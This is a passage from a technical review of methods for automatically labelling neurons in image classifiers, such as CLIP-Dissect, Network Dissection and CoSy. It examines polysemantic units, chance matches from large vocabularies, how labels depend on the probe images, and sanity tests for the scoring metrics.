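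*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* charts what activates two units in the last block of ResNet-50 at each activation level. It uses one average activation per image, so these examples don't depend on the borders of an active region. Unit 140 responds to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varies with the level. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The largest weights in its explanation are for snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97).

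Oikarinen and Weng treat these as two separate roles for unit 136. They may be right, but the sled suggests that some of the animals could be huskies in snow. Comparing the unit's responses to dogs on snow and dogs on grass would test this. If it responds as strongly to dogs on grass, "dog" belongs in the description. If it doesn't, the unit may respond to snow at every activation level.

### How many units change their label?

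La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 random units across the activation ranges. They judged that about 15% had related labels in every range and that the other 85% or so were polysemantic. They warn that the judgement is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units to be polysemantic, but they considered only the top 0.5% of activations.

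More labels also give more chances to find something unrelated. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of adding an unrelated concept, 84% of units would have at least one. That is close to the 85% figure, but probably by coincidence, because the two studies used formulas of different lengths and the ranges aren't really independent. Still, the rise from 31% to 85% could occur even if weaker responses were no more mixed than strong ones.

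The definition isn't quite stable either. In the 2023 paper, all of a unit's labels must be related for it to escape being called polysemantic. La Rosa later counts a unit as polysemantic if at least one range has a label that joins unrelated concepts, and he ignores default labels. By the first rule, unit 368 is polysemantic. By the second, it might not be, if each of its labels is coherent on its own. (The thesis also gives 85% as Mu and Andreas's share of units with related concepts, although their figure was 69%.)

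### Do weak activations deserve a label?

Weak activations are arguably noise that labels should leave out. The default labels support this for activations near zero. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also cites a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people often understand a unit's highest activations but quickly struggle as the range widens. If nobody can say what the images with weaker activations have in common, a label for them may only give a false sense of understanding.

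The argument for labelling weaker activations is that they also affect the network's predictions. La Rosa and colleagues set the activations in one range at a time to zero and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Zeroing the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, zeroing range 1 changed 9.7%, and zeroing any of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They conclude that activations across all the ranges matter for the network's decisions.

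This is weaker support than it seems. The ranges don't contain equal numbers of activations, and the top 0.5% had about the same effect as whole ranges that probably contain many more, so a single strong activation likely matters much more than a single weak one. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with removing the same number of activations at random. The most useful result may be the 9.7% for range 1, where 93% of units had default labels, since activations can evidently influence a prediction without having content that this method can name.

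In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured the influence of each unit separately. They set one unit of ResNet-50 at a time to zero for all of ImageNet's validation images. The impact $I_k(x)$ of unit $k$ on image $x$ combines the resulting changes in accuracy and in loss, a measure of how much probability the network gives to the correct answer. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and computed the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$:

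$$\text{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I_k(x)|}$$

If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images included | First layer | Last block | All units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.03% (as in MILAN) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
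| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses account for only 1.5% of a unit's impact on average, although each has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image. In the first layer, impact is spread almost evenly across images. This may harm labels less than expected, because colour labels, which are common in early layers, held up best in CLIP-Dissect's wider check.

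Two features of the calculation can make weak activations look more important than they are. First, the formula uses absolute values, so small helpful and harmful changes add up instead of cancelling out, and random shifts over tens of thousands of images can amount to a large share of the total. Second, setting a unit to zero removes any constant part of its activation. A unit with an activation of 0.5 on every image would have an impact on all of them, although the 0.5 carries no information about what an image shows. Replacing the activation with the unit's average would better test whether its variation matters.

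The two experiments still make it hard to dismiss everything below the top 0.2% or 0.5% as irrelevant, but they don't show that every weak activation has a meaning that can be put into words. A sensible compromise would be to label a weaker range only if its label clearly beats the one the same search finds for shuffled activations. The program should also state the range each label covers, so that nobody reads "skiing" as a description of the whole unit.

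### Describing what suppresses a unit

The lowest activations of some units are also worth describing. If a unit's activation can fall below its usual level, certain pictures may lower it as reliably as others raise it. The DenseNet161 results hint at this, since only 5% of units had a default label in the most negative range.

The most systematic attempt to describe both ends of a unit's response range comes from neuroscience. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque's cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They used digital twins, networks trained on recordings to predict how strongly each neuron would fire for any picture, instead of showing the monkeys new pictures. Each twin gives one number per neuron and image, so a labelling program can treat a modelled neuron like any other unit.

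For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted responses. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these pictures in detail, then wrote separate descriptions of what activates and what suppresses the neuron. The researchers included suppression only for neurons with substantial baseline activity, because a neuron that is usually inactive can't become much less active. They also adjusted all pictures to the same overall signal strength within the area the neuron responds to, so that the least activating pictures would not just be those with little contrast.

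The descriptions were tested by having an image generator make new pictures from them. A program then shifted, rotated and resized each picture to get the most extreme response. Random pictures went through the same adjustments. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture produced a response more extreme, in the intended direction, than 95% or 99% of the responses to natural images.

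| Description | Beyond 5%, generated | Beyond 5%, random | Beyond 1%, generated | Beyond 1%, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4, activating | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, descriptions of suppressing pictures worked about as well as descriptions of activating ones. In V1, they led to a picture in the lowest 1% of responses for nearly half of the neurons. Relaxing the target to the lowest 10% raised the success rate only to 59.5%, so the neurons for which the descriptions worked seem to be distinct from the rest.

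Lad and colleagues speculate that this happens because a picture can fail to match a V1 neuron's preferred pattern in many ways, such as having the wrong orientation or stripe width, and one description may not cover them all. Language and image generators may also be too imprecise to capture such details. The same problem could affect simple units in the early layers of image models.

All these tests used the digital twins, not living neurons, and covered only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well. The researchers also warn that the twins, the caption writer and the image generator may share tendencies learned from similar pictures. Random pictures did much worse on the same twins, so shared tendencies can't explain the whole result. But the success rates may not hold for pictures unlike those in ImageNet.

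For many units in image models, the least activating pictures would be uninformative. If a layer replaces negative values with zero, thousands of pictures can tie for the lowest value, and any selection of 15 would be arbitrary. A program could instead rank the pictures by the unit's value before the replacement.

Describing both extremes also leaves out the responses in between, since 30 pictures are a tiny fraction of 1.2 million. Lad and colleagues argue that neurons with baseline activity respond in a graded, roughly linear way to how much a picture resembles what activates them and what suppresses them. If so, the two descriptions could also predict intermediate responses. Their tests don't check this, because each generated picture was meant to produce one extreme. If the argument is right, pictures that combine features from both descriptions should produce intermediate responses.

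## Labels that come from the vocabulary, the probe images or the describing model

A label is *imported* if it names a concept that the unit's activations give no evidence for. The word must then have come from the labelling tool's concept set, its probe images or the model that writes its descriptions. The label "skiing" misses most of what activates its unit, but it is not imported, because pictures of skiing do activate the unit.

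An imported label does no better than a random one on the usual scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images activate a unit and 40 images fit the label "music". If two of those 40 activate the unit, the label's precision is 2/40, or 0.05, which is also the share of all images that activate the unit. Knowing that an image fits "music" doesn't help predict whether it activates the unit, so the correlation between the two is zero.

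This test has to use the kind of images the network is meant for. A unit in a network that classifies satellite images might respond to photographs of anglers. But if no satellite image shows an angler, "fishing" doesn't describe anything the unit does in normal use.

### The best match when nothing matches

CLIP-Dissect gives every unit the highest-scoring word in its concept set, even if no word fits. For one unit in the first layer of ResNet-152, that word was "music". Oikarinen and Weng think the label is wrong. Neither MILAN nor the people who described the unit found a clear concept for it, so it may have no short description.

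A long word list can make such a label look well supported. Suppose a unit's activations have nothing to do with any of the $N$ words on the list, and the words' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The probability that even the highest score is less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is

$$P(\text{highest} < z) = \Phi(z)^N$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the same probability for a single draw. Setting this to one half gives the typical highest score.

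| Independent words | Typical highest score by chance, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 3.5 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 |

By chance, a word picked in advance would score 4.0 or higher about once in 29,000 tries, but the best-scoring of 20,000 words would do so about half the time.

Real scores don't meet these assumptions. Words such as "sea", "ocean" and "beach" get similar scores on any picture, so 20,000 real words amount to fewer independent draws. This lowers the chance score, but even 1,000 independent words typically produce one of 3.2. Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution, which could raise or lower the figures.

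With fewer images, an unrelated word is also more likely to score highly by chance. If the score is a correlation over $n$ independent images, the scores of unrelated words have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best of 20,000 unrelated words would then have a correlation of about 0.02 over 50,000 images, but nearly 0.4 over 100 images. CLIP-Dissect uses a different score, but also relies on only 100 images per unit.

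A short list may leave out the right word. When Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final layer of ResNet-50, the labels' MPNet similarity to the class names rose from 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000. The longer list raises the typical chance score only from 3.5 to 4.0, which seems an acceptable trade-off. Similarity was 0.97 when the list consisted of the 1,000 class names, but real applications rarely have such a list. Broden's vocabulary, for example, includes only 267 of the 365 scene classes that one of the tested networks recognises, so a method restricted to it can't give the exact label for the other 98.

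### Words with no matching pictures

Bai and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-50, using probe images from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 everyday categories. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "processor" and another "zebra", although CIFAR-100 has neither category. MILAN's description of the "processor" unit mentioned lines. The descriptions of the "zebra" unit from MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect both mentioned yellow or orange.

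These labels are probably wrong, but they may not be random, since processors sit on boards covered with lines and zebras have stripes. In ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect also chose "zebra" for a unit that, according to Oikarinen and Weng, probably just detects stripes. The runner-up words would help to show whether a label reflects a pattern the unit detects. If "grid", "stripes" and "mesh" come just behind "zebra", the unit probably responds to a pattern, but if the next words are "music" and "habitat", it may match no word on the list.

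A label can be correct when no probe image shows the concept. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the final layer of ResNet-50 using probe images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units, in one case from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is far better than chance, so the method must detect something relevant that the pictures have in common. But about six in ten of these labels were wrong, and a user without pictures of dogs or birds could not have told which ones.

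Bai and colleagues also replaced only the captioning model in Describe-and-Dissect with CLIP, which picked one word for each top-activating image from the fixed list of 20,000 words. On the final layer of ResNet-50, the labels' average MPNet similarity to the class names barely changed, falling from 0.459 to 0.447. On intermediate layers, the labels were noticeably worse, and in some cases GPT-3.5 failed to identify what the words had in common.

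Units in the final layer respond to classes that people have already named, so a single word often comes close to describing them. A unit in an earlier layer might respond to rounded metal edges, and CLIP would have to label one picture "kettle", another "trumpet" and a third "bumper". Each word fits its picture, but none describes the edges that the pictures share. A good result on the final layer is therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed list works for other layers.

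### The same units with different probe images

Most programs select the top-activating images by rank, so they always find some. Network Dissection, for instance, treats the top 0.5% of locations as active on any set of images. If a unit responds to buses and the images contain none, its top 0.5% consists of whatever else activates it most.

Even a perfect bus unit can fail to get the label "bus" if buses are rare. If they cover only 0.02% of all locations, the IoU for "bus" can't exceed 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, which isn't above the method's threshold.

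Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much units' labels depend on the probe images. They applied Network Dissection to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with Pascal, both of which are part of Broden. They then compared the labels of the 123 units that passed the threshold on both sets.

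| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

About half the units got very different labels. The paper gives the number as 60 in one place and 69 in another, and the longer list includes two units labelled "car" and "bus", which many people would call similar. Unit 446 shows how misleading a single collection can be. It looks like a good pool-table detector with ADE20k, but with only Pascal it looks like a TV-monitor detector, with an IoU more than twice the threshold.

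The units could instead be polysemantic, responding to one concept in ADE20k images and another in Pascal images. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 pairs of labels on both collections. With seven exceptions, the label from one collection scored below 0.04 on the other, which they took as evidence against polysemantic units.

This check has a flaw, because the two collections use different names for the same things. In 20 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train" or "potted plant", and its score on ADE20k is exactly zero. ADE20k seems to list these objects as "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant". If so, a zero means only that no pixel in ADE20k has the Pascal name, and the check can't settle whether these 20 units respond to the objects in both collections. Unit 309, for example, got "washer" from ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.109, and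 "bus" from Pascal. "Autobus" must have scored no higher than "washer", but it could still have scored well above 0.04, and the unit could respond to both washers and buses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. If they are right, many of the labels reflect what was in the collection.

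### Fishing in satellite images

Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect to label units in a ResNet-50 trained to sort EuroSAT satellite images into ten types of land cover. The probe images were a mixture of EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden. The most common label in Layer 4 was "fishing", given to 853 of the 2,048 units (41.65%). Another 29.74% had labels containing "pink" or "purple". The researchers removed each group of units from the network and measured the network's accuracy.

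| Land cover | Nothing removed | "Fishing" removed | "Pink" and "purple" removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual crops | 95.00% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| Forest | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67% | 93.67% | 0% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 96.00% | 62.00% |
| Industrial | 96.80% | 96.80% | 0% |
| Pasture | 91.50% | 91.50% | 0% |
| Permanent crops | 90.80% | 90.80% | 18.80% |
| Residential | 98.67% | 98.67% | 0% |
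| River | 92.80% | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Sea or lake | 97.33% | 97.33% | 0% |
| Average | 95.26% | 95.26% | 24.33% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the "fishing" units are irrelevant to the task. They regard "pink" and "purple" as spurious correlations, colours that seem unrelated to land cover but the network has linked to several classes.

Another possible explanation for "fishing" is that the 853 units already had zero activation on satellite images. This would explain why removing them didn't change the accuracy for any class, to two decimal places. In that case, the top-activating images must have come from ImageNet or Broden, or the units were inactive on every probe image and the program had to choose among tied images.

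A tie could also explain why so many units share one label. If a unit's activation is zero on every image, a program may take the images at the start of its list, which will be the same for every such unit. The first class in ImageNet is the tench, a fish often photographed in the hands of the person who caught it. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) reports that GPT-4V described the tench unit in the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 as "people holding fish". Captions of similar pictures could well lead to "fishing". This is a guess, since the order of the images and the way the program breaks ties are unknown, but looking at the top-activating images of a few "fishing" units would be an easy check.

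The label probably does not reflect water in the satellite images. Removing units that respond to water should change the accuracy for rivers or for seas and lakes, but the accuracy for both classes stayed the same.

The network clearly relies on the "pink" and "purple" units, but it's doubtful whether it uses them to detect those colours in satellite images. The units may respond to pink objects in ImageNet and to something different in satellite images, such as a texture or a shade of green, and the table would look the same. Showing that the network relies on pink would require changing the colours in satellite images and checking whether its outputs change.

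The size of the drop is also hard to interpret without a control. In a second satellite network, Bai and colleagues removed random units from one layer at a time, without retraining the classifier that used them. Removing between 23% and 57% of a layer lowered accuracy from 71.63% to between 45.0% and 66.6%. Much of the damage to the EuroSAT network might therefore come from removing 609 units that are active on satellite images, whatever they respond to. Accuracy fell to exactly zero for six classes, which suggests that the damaged network almost always chose one of the other four.

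If the network relies on a spurious colour, its owner should retrain it. If the word came from ImageNet or Broden, the network may be fine and only the label needs replacing. Relabelling the units with EuroSAT images alone would give strong evidence about which explanation is correct.

### Captions and themes that the describing model invents

When a captioning model describes something that isn't in the picture, the false detail can end up in the label. Bai and colleagues report that BLIP, the captioning model in Describe-and-Dissect, and its successor BLIP-2 sometimes repeat nonsensical elements. The windmill caption in their prompt, which mentions the red door twice, may be an example. It seems at least as likely that BLIP mistook a piece of cloth for a windmill as that there was one among the "multicolored textiles".

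The word "resting" in the label for the animal-ears unit could also be invented, if most of the unit's top-activating images don't show resting animals.

Newer describing models don't reliably fix this. For some units in the early layers, BLIP-2 missed simple visual features that BLIP had caught, and the labels became vague or named irrelevant things. Other omissions come from converting images to text. Bai and colleagues expect their method to miss purely visual properties such as contrast, because GPT-3.5 receives only the captions. CLIP's low sensitivity to backgrounds caused another omission, when CLIP-Dissect missed that a unit in ResNet-152 responds to white backgrounds.

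A describing model can also report a common theme where there is none, even if every caption is accurate. This is the best-match problem again, but without a written list of possible matches. Suppose the model could report any of 100 unrelated broad themes, such as "outdoor scenes", and each fits 40% of all pictures. A given theme has only a 3.4% chance of fitting at least 10 of 15 random pictures, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 100 will. A model told to describe what most of the pictures have in common will then nearly always have a theme to report, even for a unit whose top-activating images are a random sample.

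Hoang and colleagues arrange a unit's top-activating images in a grid and ask GPT-4V for the common concept. Some answers were useless, such as one about "a variety of objects in different settings". The researchers added these to the prompt as examples of what not to write, which helped somewhat. In other cases GPT-4V refused to answer, apparently when the images had no single concept in common.

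To get more answers, the program filters the pictures before making the grid. From the 50 images with the highest activations, it keeps the 36 that are most alike according to CLIP, minimizing the largest distance between any two. In an experiment on units of a CLIP model, it started from 100 images and apparently still kept only 36. This kind of filter makes any set of pictures look more coherent than it is. If 40 of the 100 images show video games and the other 60 show unrelated things, the grid given to GPT-4V may contain only video games.

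### Open vocabularies

One response to missing words is to let users choose their own. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does this for methods that need marked regions. The user lists concepts, and a segmentation model called CAT-Seg labels the pixels that show each one. The program then searches for a logical formula for each activation range, as it would with regions marked by people. The user can keep separate lists for objects, parts and colours, inspect the results, and add or remove concepts.

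La Rosa and Gilpin compared this with human annotations for 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the strongest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's regions and 0.070 with human ones. In the weakest range it was 0.212 and 0.219. (The published results for their method in the second and third ranges are identical on all three measures, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

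These figures show that the regions are good enough to find overlapping formulas, but not that the formulas are right. The program uses CAT-Seg's regions both to choose a label and to score it, so a consistent mistake by CAT-Seg counts as a success. Segmentation also forces a choice, because CAT-Seg has to assign every pixel to something on the list. If the list has "tree" but not "grass", it may label some lawns as trees. Revising the list after seeing the labels can fix such errors, but it also lets users keep adjusting until the labels match what they expected. Revising the list on one set of images and scoring the labels on another would be safer.

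The main benefit may be that researchers can use pictures like those the network was trained on, because they no longer need human annotations. For the EuroSAT network, this would mean using only satellite images, with a list of land-cover terms, if the segmentation model can handle satellite images.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) doesn't need a separate describing model. Its units respond to text as well as images, so a program can feed 98,619 words into the network and name each unit after the words that activate it most. With so many words, the top one would typically score about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. The unit's top-activating images provide an independent check, because a word that ranked first by chance would be unlikely to fit them. *Sparse CLIP* reports that the words and images agree for most units. The method only works for networks that process both text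 and images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many commonly used concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The class "bathroom", for instance, was explained by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The researchers recommend limiting vocabularies to concepts that networks learn easily. This would remove some implausible labels, but it could also remove the word for a unit's real trigger.

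### Leaving a unit without a label

The obvious remedy for forced choice is to let a method leave units unlabelled, but it is difficult to decide when it should. FALCON labels only units that meet its criteria. When Hoang and colleagues tried it on 100 units in the final layer of ResNet-50, it labelled 11, while their own method labelled 99. All 100 units stand for known classes, so FALCON's 89 omissions were unnecessary.

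MILAN occasionally labels a unit "Nothing", as it did for one unit in the CIFAR-100 comparison. This could mean either that MILAN found no concept or that the active regions were dark and empty.

Scoring methods can discourage abstention. For each label, Hoang and colleagues generate pictures that fit it and pictures of closely related things that don't. The score is the share of pairs in which the fitting picture activates the unit more. A random label should score about 0.5 on average, but a refusal by GPT-4V scored 0, so an honest "no common concept" counted as worse than a random word.

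A simpler rule is to set a threshold on the matching score. Oikarinen and Weng had people rate labels as good (1), partly good (0.5) or bad (0), and looked for the lowest CLIP-Dissect score above which ratings averaged at least 0.75. By that standard, 69.7% of the units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and 77.8% of those in ResNet-50 were interpretable.

The threshold separates good labels from bad ones only moderately well. Labels below it still had an average rating of 0.53, so rejecting them all would remove about as much good description as bad. The averages imply that roughly 40% of the rated units fell below the threshold. Because the researchers chose the threshold using these same ratings, the 0.75 figure would probably be a little lower on new units.

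Human ratings are a weak check on imported labels. In a larger study, Oikarinen and Weng gave some units a word picked at random from the concept set. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, crowd workers rated these random words 2.61 on average, compared with 3.57 for CLIP-Dissect's labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels were clearly better, but the random words still scored close to the neutral rating of 3. Any study of this kind should include random labels, because without them a rating of 2.6 might look like partial success.

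A better threshold would come from shuffled activations, which are also a useful control for long formulas and weaker activation ranges. The search runs many times on shuffled activations, and a real label counts as supported only if it beats, say, 95% of the best scores from those runs. This accounts for the length of the word list and for related words, because shuffling leaves the relations between words unchanged. Untrained networks, which revealed the default labels, are a useful control for the same reason.

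Shuffling has limits. With a 5% error rate, about 100 units in a layer of 2,048 would pass even if none of them matched anything, so a large study needs a stricter rule. Shuffling also requires many repetitions. This is practical with CLIP-Dissect, which labels five layers in minutes, but MAIA costs about $0.65 per unit, so a thousand repetitions would cost about $650 per unit. Most importantly, shuffling only tests whether the label and activations match on the probe images. If the "fishing" units respond to ImageNet's anglers, their label will pass.

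### Matching the probe images to the network

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the final layer of their scene network on each collection of probe images, using the network's original predictions as the correct answers. The retrained version reproduced 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. ADE20k is therefore the better choice by this measure, though neither result is close to perfect. This kind of check is easy to run before any labelling.

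Oikarinen and Weng's results support the advice. They labelled the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 using several sets of probe images, with the 1,000 class names as the concept set.

| Probe images | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.4% |

Adding Broden to ImageNet did no harm here, presumably because each unit still responded most strongly to pictures of its own class. But if many units in the EuroSAT network had no strong response to any satellite image, the extra pictures could have determined their labels. Mixed probe images are therefore riskiest for the units that are hardest to label.

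Bai and colleagues, discussing their generated pictures, argue that a label should describe a unit's behaviour on all inputs, which is a reason not to restrict the images too much. A unit labelled "car" should respond to every kind of car, not just those in the training data, and if it doesn't, a narrower label would be better. This is a fair point when the goal is to learn how a network will react to unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't justify using a label from ImageNet to explain how a network classifies farmland.

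The program can meet both aims by labeling the unit separately on each collection and recording which collection each label came from. It should also report how strongly the top-activating images activate the unit compared with the images the network normally receives. A unit could then have the entry "ImageNet: fishing; EuroSAT: no response", and the owner of the satellite network would know to ignore it.

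## Which tests reveal which errors

Most labelling methods test their labels in some way, but misleading labels often pass. A test that uses only images that activate the unit misses labels that are too general. Labels that are too specific pass when the test uses only pictures made to fit the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues name cost as one of the main reasons human studies usually measure only recall. Recall depends only on the active images, so ten or a hundred ratings per label may be enough. Most other scores need a rating for every probe image, which can mean 50,000 ratings.

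Replacing the raters with a model makes ratings cheaper, but it doesn't help if the data lack the images that would expose the error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which labels features that respond to text, gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description "Tom" gets a perfect score, because the samples used for checking have the same gap as those used for labelling. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with F1-scores of at least 0.995, and the rest were too general to varying degrees.

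### Tests on generated pictures

*CoSy* tests labels from any method on generated pictures. An image generator draws a set of pictures of the label, typically 50. The program runs them through the network together with a control set of ordinary pictures, usually the validation images of the network's own dataset. It then compares the activations with two scores. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one generated and one control picture, in which the generated picture activates the unit more:

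$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|C|}\sum_{g \in G}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}[a(g) > a(x)]$$

Here $G$ is the set of generated pictures, $C$ is the control set, and chance is 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

Both scores easily separate correct labels from random ones. For 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen class names had 0.44 to 0.49. But a slightly wrong label is harder to detect than a random one.

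Suppose a unit responds equally to all boats, and 3% of the control images show one. Generated pictures of canoes activate the unit more than the other 97% of control images do, and rank above the control boats half the time on average. The label "canoe" therefore has an AUC of about 0.985, the same as the correct label, "boat". The AUC for "vehicle" is only about 0.59 if one in five generated vehicles is a boat and pictures without boats are equally likely to rank above or below each other. The test thus behaves much like precision, which penalises "vehicle" but not "canoe".

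As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, a test of this kind treats only the generated pictures as examples of the label, although some control images show the same thing. It therefore counts many correct examples as non-examples. AUC and MAD suit this test because such omissions barely change them, but they also barely change when a label omits most of what activates the unit. MAIA's test on generated pictures has the same weakness.

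*CoSy* also compares labelling methods, including INVERT, a 2023 method that chooses the dataset label whose images the unit best separates from the rest. For 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks, the average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT. INVERT scored highest on four networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect on a fifth. *CoSy* acknowledges that this comparison may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect did best on five of the six networks.

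MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator. Its labels include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw, so a test on generated pictures can fail a correct label. This seems most likely in early layers, where many units respond to colours and simple patterns. Scores for every method generally fell towards the earlier layers of a ResNet-18, but either worse labels or worse pictures could explain this.

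People who label language-model features face the same choice. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares tests on generated text to precision, and tests on known active examples to recall. According to the paper, a slightly narrow description can score highly on generated text, and a slightly broad one on active examples. The paper reports both scores, which is more informative than reporting either alone.

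### Deleting and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity tests for the scores themselves. They assume that if a label describes a unit well, damaging the label should lower its score. The tests work as follows:

1. Take a unit whose correct label is known, or at least the best label available, and list which of the $n$ probe images fit it. Compute the score.
2. For the *missing labels test*, go through the fitting images and remove each from the list with a probability of one half. The list now behaves like a label that is too specific.
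3. For the *extra labels test*, start again from the full list. If $m$ images fit, add each of the others with a probability of $m/(n-m)$, which on average doubles the list. It now behaves like a label that is too general.
4. Compute the score for each damaged list, average over repeated random draws, and count the damage as detected if the score has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

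For example, if 100 of 1,000 images fit the label, the missing labels test keeps about 50 of them on the list. The extra labels test adds each of the other 900 images with probability 1/9, which brings the list to about 200.

The researchers applied this to 18 scores, using units from image and language models in eight settings. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
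| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy (share of images on which label and unit agree) | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.81% | 99.34% |
| Score of the form used by CLIP-Dissect and MILAN | 95.89% | 58.84% |
| Correlation over all images | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation over top and random images | 87.83% | 60.26% |

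Recall never detected the added labels, because counting more images as fitting can't lower the share of active images that fit. Precision detected the deletions in 45.73% of cases, which is close to chance. If a unit is active on exactly the images that fit its label, deletions leave precision at 1. For a real unit, a random half of the fitting images will have slightly higher or lower precision than the full set, so the score falls by chance in nearly half of the cases.

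Only five of the 18 scores passed, meaning they detected over 90% of both kinds of damage on real units and on simulated ideal ones. They were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds.

Real labelling errors tend to add related images rather than random ones. For example, labelling a terrier unit "dog" adds images of other dogs. The researchers therefore repeated the extra labels test on the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Recall still detected none of the errors, and correlation detected 99.58%. Accuracy detected 71%, up from 46%, perhaps because the broader category often contains far more than twice as many images as the class it replaces.

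Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, since a score could fall every time and still rank labels badly. The researchers also checked how consistently each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts. On a scale where random guessing is close to 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but adding 1 to every activation in one network cut its result from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the published table (the text gives different numbers). Correlation is the better choice because such a shift doesn't affect it. Most of these units belonged to final layers or to networks trained on named concepts, so this comparison of scores is less certain for ordinary intermediate units.

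### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Recall and precision each miss certain errors, whether the concept is common or rare. Most of the other scores fail only when few images fit the label, because the many images that neither fit it nor activate the unit then outweigh the mistakes.

Suppose a label fits 50 of 50,000 images, as a single ImageNet class does in the validation set, and an ideal unit is active on exactly those 50.

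| Score | Correct label | Half deleted | Doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
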